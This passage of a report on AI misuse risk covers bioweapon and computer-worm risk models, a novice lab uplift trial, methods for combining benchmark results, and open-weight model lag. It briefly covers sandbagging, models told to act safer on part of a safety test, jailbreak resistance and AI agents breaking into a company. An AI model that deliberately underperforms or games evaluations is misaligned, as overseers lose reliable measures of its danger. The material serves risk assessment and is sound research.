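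Multiplying the central values in the table gives nearly the same yearly risks as the simulation, 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. It also shows how much each change contributes. If only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rises, as in the hypothetical trial, the risk is 2.9 times the baseline. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success of biologists with PhDs and multiplies the third group's success by ten, which brings the risk to 4.2 times the baseline. Finally, he assumes that twice as many people in the two less expert groups will try once they know that AI can help them, which brings the risk to seven times the baseline. The trial result alone therefore accounts for about a third of the added risk, and the rest depends on judgements about things the trial wouldn't measure.

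The second evaluation result, on attack plans, doesn't change any number in the table, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the newcomers, who could do the synthesis only with AI.

The number of people who would try is probably the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence, including records of past terrorism, attempts to assassinate US presidents, and a survey of experts and superforecasters. The survey answers for biologists with PhDs ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per million. He chose 0.3 per million because some answers seemed unreasonably high and he suspected respondents had misread the question. Using even the low end of the survey answers, 1 per million, would nearly triple the baseline risk.

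The number of deaths comes from the history of natural pandemics, so the estimate includes the rare disasters that SaferAI's cyber models leave out. Most of the averages that Righetti compared were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excluded the rare epidemics with over 100 million deaths.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This supports the model only modestly, because the reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered.

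### Forecasts tied to a virology test

A panel can also estimate the total risk directly, without estimating separate factors. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

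The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems with virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may have causes other than skill at troubleshooting. Most of the panel didn't expect this test result until after 2030. Someone who learned that AI had achieved it by 2026 would also conclude that AI was improving faster than expected, and would probably raise their estimate of its other dangerous capabilities. A conditional forecast includes all these effects, whereas a factor in Righetti's model is supposed to isolate one.

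In fact, AI had reached this result by April 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. AI had probably also reached another result in the survey, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps people in a laboratory, which neither of the studies above did. The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour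 sessions between June and August 2025. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

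Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could lower the chance of success or more than double it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

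The models available to the AI group included o3, which had matched the virologists, so the inference gap between test and laboratory was large. Hong and colleagues suggest that the questions in such tests use expert language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models also often gave incorrect information on the task that required the most specialised analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

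The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

### What a trial can replace

In a risk model, a trial like this can replace the experts' guess about how much AI improves novices' laboratory success. For the core sequence, the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If that ratio applied to everyone in Righetti's model without a PhD, and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise by about 8%. Across the ratio's range, the change would run from an 8% fall to a 35% rise. The effect is small largely because biologists with PhDs, whom the trial didn't include, account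 for about three-quarters of the baseline risk.

The trial can also show whether AI has reached a capability threshold. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the numbers of people who finished, puts the AI group between 10 percentage points below the internet group and 7 points above it. Even the upper end is less than the ten-point gain in Righetti's hypothetical trial. But the two trials aren't fully comparable, because Righetti's participants would have three months to complete one continuous procedure, while the real participants had eight weeks and worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified.

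The real participants were also given a laboratory and its materials, so the trial gives no information about the third row of the table. They were paid by the hour, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Real attackers may be less persistent. Righetti estimates that only about a third of those willing to spend a month on such a project would continue for three months. Estimates of the number of people who would try, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths still have to come from other sources.

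The result also goes out of date quickly. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, and much stronger models have appeared since. Novices may get better at using AI, or get tools that make it easier to use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors, so its modest result doesn't come from a critic of his approach.

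Repeating the trial with newer models would turn it into a key risk indicator. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely a major outbreak would be in 2028, given different results from a repeat trial. A major outbreak meant one that people caused, accidentally or deliberately, and that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The forecasters expected 7% of the group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

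This curve is much flatter than Righetti's. A 20-point rise in novices' success rate, from 5% to 25%, adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk from all actors and accidents. In Righetti's model, a 10-point rise adds 0.9 percentage points from lone wolves alone. Part of the gap arises because Righetti counts smaller epidemics, assumes no new safeguards and includes AI's help to people with PhDs. But a developer with a risk limit of 1% a year would get different answers from the two curves.

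The virology test also seems to have had less influence than the first panel's answers implied. Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3 had matched the virologists, yet their forecasters' median for 2028 was 0.3%, not 1.5%. This shows that a developer couldn't have inferred a 1.5% risk from the test result alone. It doesn't prove that anyone failed to follow their own earlier forecast, because the two panels had different members. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

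### Computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) apply a similar method to worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They estimate that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

In their hypothetical evaluation study, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit", their term for attack code powerful enough to drive such a worm. They consider this the main thing less skilled attackers lack. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round.

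The risk model has three parts: how many actors have the capability, how willing they are to use it, and how much damage a worm would do. If AI reached the hypothetical result, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. To avoid relying on the model alone, Halstead and Righetti also asked for direct estimates covering all worms in the year, not just the first. In these estimates, the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

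Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed about its sources, particularly how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level groups are. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the results as order-of-magnitude guides.

The forecasts of when AI would reach this level may have been too late, as in biology. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative because Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They don't think AI has met their condition, since no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public when they wrote. But they can't rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it.

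### Actors, severity and safeguards

Righetti divides potential attackers by education and leaves out states and larger groups, so he regards his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk. Halstead and Righetti include everyone from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states, using categories based on the RAND levels in SaferAI's cyber models. The Forecasting Research Institute's question covers all actors without separating them, so a reader can't tell whether the extra risk comes from novices or experts, and can't use the novice trial to correct the estimate.

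The severity measure determines which tolerances an estimate can be compared with. The institute's estimate can be compared with a limit on the chance of an epidemic above a certain size, whereas Righetti estimates both the chance of an epidemic and the expected deaths. Halstead and Righetti also give a probability and an average, but only for economic damage, not for effects on health and international politics.

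Righetti says that $100 billion in added yearly harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition describes the size of a disaster, while Righetti's figure is an average over many years, most of which have no epidemic. A single epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would far exceed $100 billion at the value he assigns to each life, with or without AI. Halstead and Righetti leave the acceptable level of risk to future work, and point out that even the thresholds for severity differ a hundredfold, from $1 billion in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, to OpenAI's $100 billion.

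Righetti's main estimates include no new safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about such safeguards in a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% without them, and at 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and governments required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. An AI developer controls only some of them, so it couldn't claim the whole reduction when setting its own control targets.

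For worms, the default scenario is an open-weight release without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti asked about two alternatives: restricting access and adding safeguards against misuse, or giving trusted defenders the model four months before its open release. The median respondents expected each to reduce the risk, but individual estimates varied widely, and several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Respondents also thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, but they disagreed about whether states or mid-level groups account for most of the added risk. Restricting access could remove much of that risk if it comes mostly from mid-level groups, but far less if it comes mostly from states.

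## Combining many evaluation results into one indicator

Righetti's estimate for epidemics starts from two evaluation results, and the estimate for computer worms from one. A developer about to release a model may have dozens. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 15 sets of tests for cybersecurity alone, including hacking contests, multiple-choice quizzes and simulated networks. Some results will be high and others low, and the developer has to decide what they jointly imply about risk.

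SaferAI's 2025 risk models avoid this problem by linking each parameter to a single benchmark. Each member of the ransomware panel made 50 estimates. If each of the ten factors depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, an expert would have to judge 25 combinations per factor, or 250 in total, and a third benchmark would raise the total to 1,250. Murray and colleagues use only one benchmark partly because adding a second "squares the effort" unless somebody can specify how the two are correlated, and partly because tasks from different benchmarks have no common ranking by difficulty. They therefore split each scenario into steps narrow enough for one benchmark to cover, and leave better ways of combining results to future work.

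### Four simple rules

Suppose an AI model scores 0.9 on a test of finding software flaws, 0.8 on writing malware and 0.3 on moving through a network undetected. Suppose also that the developer requires extra safeguards when the combined score reaches 0.6.

| Rule | Combined score | Reaches 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Any single result is enough (maximum) | 0.9 | Yes |
| Average | 0.67 | Yes |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 0.3 | No |
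| Product | 0.22 | No |

If an attacker needs all three skills, the weakest link and the product are the natural choices. The product would be exactly right if each score were the probability of completing a step after succeeding at the previous ones. Benchmark scores aren't such probabilities, so the scenario models convert them before multiplying. The product also needs its own threshold, because a model that scored 0.6 on all three tests would reach the limit on each but have a product of only 0.216, the same as this model's.

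The weakest-link rule assumes that the attacker depends on AI for every step. A criminal group that already knows how to move through networks needs help only with the first two steps, so the model's low score of 0.3 for that movement hardly reduces the risk to victims. The rule should therefore use the combined ability of the attacker and the AI model at each step, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

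Taking the maximum score suits risks with alternative routes to harm, where one strong skill is enough. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The drawback is that false alarms become more likely as tests are added. If each of 30 independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 79%. A single high result is therefore a better reason to investigate further than to halt development.

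Averaging works for several imperfect measurements of the same skill because their errors partly cancel out. It is unsuitable for three different skills. If causing harm requires all three, a high score on one can't make up for lacking another, and if any one is enough, a low score on one doesn't rule out harm through another. A developer could also easily manipulate the average. Adding a fourth test on which the model scored 0.2 would lower it from 0.67 to 0.55, and the model would no longer need extra safeguards, although its abilities hadn't changed.

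### Counting the same evidence twice

A developer can also use evaluation results to update the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose the odds of danger before testing are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Two tests each signal danger for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by four. If the tests make their errors independently, two positive results change the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. If both tests measure exactly the same thing, the second result adds no information, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%.

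Most pairs of tests are probably only partly independent. If, given the first result, the second were only twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the probability would be 47%. The error grows with each test that the developer wrongly counts as independent. If four positive results really came from one test, counting them as independent would give a probability of 97% instead of the correct 31%.

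Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many* (2026) finds that a single underlying component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in the scores it analyses. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for ten common benchmarks and 156 language models. But individual pairs of benchmarks can differ from this pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, have a correlation of only 0.04, though some correlations in that study may rest on as few as five models.

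Combining two results double counts evidence if the tests make the same mistakes. A high correlation doesn't prove that they do, because two accurate tests of the same danger would also agree. Two collections of contest puzzles, for example, might both overstate what an AI model can do in a company's network. All the tests might also understate a model's abilities if the testers used poor tools or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such underestimation would outweigh every other parameter in their risk models if they included it. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce that chance.

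Murray and colleagues also compared the uplift estimates that a language model, serving as the expert, made from Cybench and from BountyBench. For AI models with known scores on both benchmarks, the two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The researchers take this as evidence that the estimator is consistent. The agreement could also mean that the two benchmarks provide much the same information, in which case a developer shouldn't count them as two separate warnings.

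### Estimating a hidden ability

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates an ability nobody can observe directly. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the common two-parameter version, which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies to language models, the chance of success is

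P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. If the discrimination is 3, those chances become 95% and 5%.

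This could solve the ranking problem in SaferAI's method, because tasks from several benchmarks would share one scale of difficulty. Analysts could pick five levels on that scale, describe the tasks that a model at each level would usually solve, and ask the experts five questions per factor instead of 25. This approach also relaxes the assumption that a model which solves a hard task can solve every easier one, since it only requires success to be more likely on easier tasks. It can also compare models evaluated on different sets of tests.

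The resulting score is harder to explain than a percentage. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if the tasks they fail differ in discrimination. One model could cross a developer's threshold while the other stayed below it, so the developer would have to publish the fitted values for the tasks as well as the scores.

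An odd pattern of answers can also be a warning. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to be extra cautious on only part of a safety test, which made the models look safer than they normally are. By measuring how improbable each pattern of answers was, the researchers detected at least 80% of these cases, with the false alarm rate set at 10%. Detecting a model that changes its behaviour evenly across the whole test requires an earlier estimate of its ability. A model that chose which questions to fail might also be harder to detect than one following instructions.

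### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope that reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

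Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but the results overlapped enough to place all the models on one scale. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and fixed its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The published index is rescaled to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

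An index score like 150 would mean little to a specialist estimating the success of a ransomware attack. Ho and colleagues suggest translating such scores into the length of tasks a model can do, measured in human working time, which is the kind of measure the UK AI Security Institute uses for cyber tasks. Their capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. A specialist could more easily judge how much a criminal would gain from an AI model that can do tasks that take a person a day than from one that scores 150.

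To build the index, Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent everything a model can do. They admit this is false, but use the assumption because it is simple and predicts most benchmarks reasonably well. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Two models with the same index score could therefore differ considerably in programming, a skill that matters a great deal for cyber risk.

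A general score can hide a specific danger even more easily if few of its benchmarks test for that danger. *Frontier Lag* groups the benchmarks behind the index into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts over several steps), knowledge and writing. None of these groups is specific to virology or persuasion. If further training raised a model's score on one test of dangerous biology from 20% to 80% and left its other results unchanged, a plain average of 38 benchmarks would rise by only 1.6 percentage points. The index doesn't use a plain average, but it too would probably change little. Conversely, progress in mathematics and writing could raise the index without making the model more useful to a criminal.

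The index is also least certain for the most capable models. Few models do well on the hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks. A general score seems most useful as a first filter, much like training compute. A large rise would be a reason to run more specific tests, which may still be needed when the rise is small.

### Applying the method to dangerous capabilities

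*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial language models for chemical and biological risks. It used item response theory to estimate each model's hazardous knowledge from multiple-choice questions. It then measured how well each model withstood repeated attempts to draw out harmful content, and how useful its answers would be to an attacker when it complied.

The study didn't combine these measurements into one score. The correlations across models were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Models that resisted well didn't give less harmful answers when they failed. With only twelve models, these correlations are very uncertain. A rough 95% range for the highest one is about zero to 0.86, so the three abilities could be more closely related than they appear.

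A better reason to keep the measurements apart is that the condition R(k, c) ≤ T requires separate values for hazardous knowledge, which is a risk indicator, and resistance to misuse, which is a control indicator. Suppose a developer averaged high knowledge with strong resistance and reported moderate danger. If somebody stole the model and removed its safeguards, it would keep its knowledge but lose its resistance, and nobody could tell from the average how much the risk had risen.

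Jin and colleagues pair the severity of harmful answers with how often a model gives them. In a hypothetical example, one model complies with 10% of harmful requests and its answers have an average severity of 80 out of 100, while another complies with 50% at an average severity of 40. The expected severity per request is 8 for the first and 20 for the second, though the first gives more severe answers to anyone who gets past its refusals. An AI judge scored harmful answers 18.4 points higher than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models, which can't show whether a model's risk is below a tolerance.

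Safety behaviour is harder to reduce to one number than general capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful in context. These benchmarks measure what a model is willing to do, so they are closer to control indicators than to tests of dangerous capability.

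Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, were nearly duplicates, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. An average of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard could therefore give the same score to a model that refuses almost everything and one that refuses almost nothing. A benchmark's name can also mislead. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusals, but its results correlated with those of TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

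Fitting hidden-ability models also requires many test-takers, and there are far fewer AI models than school pupils. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and checked whether the tasks that best separated models in one half also did so in the other. On HarmBench, the 25 best tasks kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination, though adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%. Their study had up to 192 AI models, so estimates based on twelve should be treated with much more caution.

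### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network to combine evaluations with red-teaming results, records of past attacks, information about criminals' current methods and studies of how employees behave. SaferAI's cyber models already use such networks, but each parameter depends on one benchmark.

They begin with a threshold described in words. A model would cross it if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could respond, or caused some other rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They admit that this wording is still somewhat vague and propose breaking it down into measurable variables. Each variable becomes a node in the network, with a set of possible states.

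Their example is phishing. The variables on the attackers' side include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can choose and research their targets, how much of the work they can automate and how many messages they send. Those on the defenders' side include email filters and staff training. An illustrative network connects variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

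A simplified network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI model writes phishing emails as well as an expert, and filters let through 20% of emails regardless of quality. Employees open half of the expert-quality emails that reach them and a tenth of the crude ones. The chance that an employee opens a given email is 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 4.4%. If a writing test raises the chance that the model writes like an expert from 30% to 80%, the chance that an employee opens the email rises to 8.4%. A second writing test would update the same node, and an analyst could include the errors the two tests share in the network to prevent double counting. The analyst can also reason backwards. If an employee has opened an email, the chance that the model writes like an expert rises from 30% to 68%.

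A network like this could improve on SaferAI's phishing scenario, which relies on hacking scores. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on links in 54% of fully automated, personalised phishing emails. Emails from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails had a 12% click rate. These click rates measure the phishing step much more directly than a Cybench score does. They also suggest that the uplift depends on the attacker, since an amateur could get much better results per email while an expert would mainly save time.

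Other evidence is harder to use. Jackson and colleagues report that recorded phishing attacks rose 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Companies that sell security products may also exaggerate threats in their reports to increase sales. In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms, but companies may not use such a filter, and attackers can adapt to it.

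Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use expert estimates and count each one as a set number of observations. Suppose an expert expects employees to open 40% of a certain kind of email, and the estimate counts as 20 emails. If employees then open 16 of 80 emails in a trial, the combined estimate is (8 + 16) / 100, or 24%. If the expert's estimate counted as 80 emails instead, the combined estimate would be 30%.

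The hardest part is turning evaluation results into probabilities. Jackson and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that could inform each node, but acknowledge that no standard method exists for this conversion. Their network is an illustration, and its final node represents whether an email is opened, not financial loss. To compare the result with a risk tolerance, somebody would have to add the number of emails, the later steps of the attack and the damage.

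A fuller network would also require much of the work that SaferAI avoided. If a node depends on three others with three states each, modellers have to specify probabilities for 27 combinations, unless they make simplifying assumptions about how the influences combine. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks for a few of the most important thresholds.

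## Leading and lagging indicators of misuse

Safety engineers distinguish leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which record harm or misuse that has already occurred. An AI model's benchmark score is a leading indicator because it is available before the model has harmed anyone, while a police report on a ransomware attack is a lagging indicator. Work on key risk indicators for AI has relied mainly on leading indicators. Murray and colleagues considered using incident reports, but judged that there were too few for statistical analysis and that incidents with old models might reveal little about new ones.

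### Lessons from refineries and chemical plants

After a major incident at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the chemical industry looked for better ways to check that plants were controlling their most serious risks. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for each critical safeguard. For a plant's alarms, the leading indicator might be the share of scheduled tests that staff complete on time, and the lagging indicator might be the number of alarms that fail in use. Whether a failed safeguard leads to a small leak or a disaster is often a matter of luck, and HSE thought that too many companies relied on records of failures.

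*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) points out that HSE's guide uses "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. An alarm that fails during a routine test counts as a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, because a planned check revealed the fault. But the guide also describes lagging indicators as signs that a safeguard hasn't worked, and a broken alarm fits that description too. Hopkins concluded that the label matters little. He cared more about whether an indicator measures how well the safeguards work, and whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Managers of a plant with hundreds of leaks a year should count leaks, but if the plant goes years without one, they have to count something earlier in the chain of events, going back only as far as necessary.

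Before the major explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, BP was tracking the right measure, leaks and spills, but didn't act on it. The count rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Bonuses didn't depend on this count but did depend partly on the injury rate, which was a third of the industry average. Most injuries at such plants come from hazards like falls and vehicle accidents, so a low injury rate is poor evidence that an explosion is unlikely.

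The same measurement can lead one harm and lag another. Suppose police count the stolen company passwords for sale online. The count lags password theft, because thieves have already broken into the companies, but it leads extortion, because other criminals buy the passwords and use them to steal data. Two of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios describe these two stages. Calling an indicator "leading" therefore requires specifying the harm it is supposed to precede.

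### The signals available for AI

| Signal | When it is available | How closely it tracks harm | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Before release | Loosely, because experts have to judge what a score means for attackers | The developer, and later anyone who can test the model |
| Uplift trials | Often after release, because trials take months | Closely for the task in the trial, but not for the number of attackers or the damage | The researchers, then their readers |
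| Jailbreak rates | Before and after release | Partly, because they show that safeguards can fail but not how many attackers will try | The developer and outside testers |
| Attempted misuse | After release, often before any harm | Fairly closely, because the intentions are real, but many attempts come to nothing | The developer whose service the attacker uses |
| Underground-market activity | After criminals adopt a tool, but before some of the attacks | Fairly closely, though sellers may exaggerate | Police, security firms and others with access to criminal forums |
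| Confirmed incidents | After an attack | Closely, though AI's contribution may be unclear | Victims and investigators, and the public if they report it |
| Losses | Last, sometimes years later | Directly, apart from losses that victims conceal | Victims, insurers and police |

Attempted misuse and underground sales fall between leading and lagging indicators. They are useful because they involve real criminals but may precede most of the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The full version also covered AI-powered services for romance scams and fake identities. Each sale could lead to attacks by the buyer, although an advertisement alone doesn't show that the product works or that anyone bought it.

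Hopkins would give most weight to safeguards that fail in use, such as when a criminal exploits a jailbreak. That is reasonable for fraud, which is common and does limited damage each time. But developers should not wait for engineered epidemics to happen before measuring biological risk, so they have to rely on earlier and less direct signals.

### Enough time to respond

An early signal is useful only if people can act on it in time. The condition is:

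time from threshold to harm > time to test and decide + time to put the control in place

Suppose a developer's risk estimate reaches its tolerance when models score 60% on a benchmark, and its models gain three percentage points a month. Testing and approval take one month, and building the required security takes another five. If the developer sets its threshold at 60% and continues development, it will exceed its tolerance for six months. To have the security ready in time, it must set the threshold at 42% (60 − 3 × 6). If progress speeds up to six points a month, the threshold drops to 24%, even though the risk at 60% and the required security are the same.

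Acting earlier means the developer will sometimes pay for controls it turns out not to need. It can avoid some of that cost by responding faster, which is a good reason to follow Campos and colleagues and prepare the controls before training ends. The speed of the response can also depend on people outside the company. A developer may be able to tighten a filter within days, but a hospital may need a year to replace outdated computers.

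### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls access to the model and cannot filter requests, monitor users or ban accounts. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, so a closed model's score is early notice of a capability that will probably become available without these controls. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the delay as "preparation time" for defenders.

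Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, since January. Its list of related work, *Open-weight models*, also includes an earlier general estimate and a later one for cyber capabilities.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
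| AISI, models released January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's July range comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

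These estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter. But *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis, suggests that the general gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. AISI and Epoch AI use different cyber tests, so the October estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter delays.

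In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would reach similar ability between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that past delays don't predict whether open-weight models will match these jumps. If they do on that schedule, a hospital that needs a year to replace its computers would have had to start before either closed model appeared to finish in time.

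Open-weight models may also be cheaper to misuse. AISI estimates that one long run of the network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for either of the Claude models. A criminal who can wait a few months for an open-weight model could therefore afford almost twice as many attempts.

Software updates leave even less time. Firefox's developers may publish a security fix in the browser's source code before users receive the update, which lets attackers study the fix and work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Users can't install a fix until they receive the update, so the best control is for Firefox's developers to deliver fixes faster.

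Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument applies best to companies whose security staff can adopt new tools quickly, and many likely victims don't have such staff.

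### What developers' threat reports show

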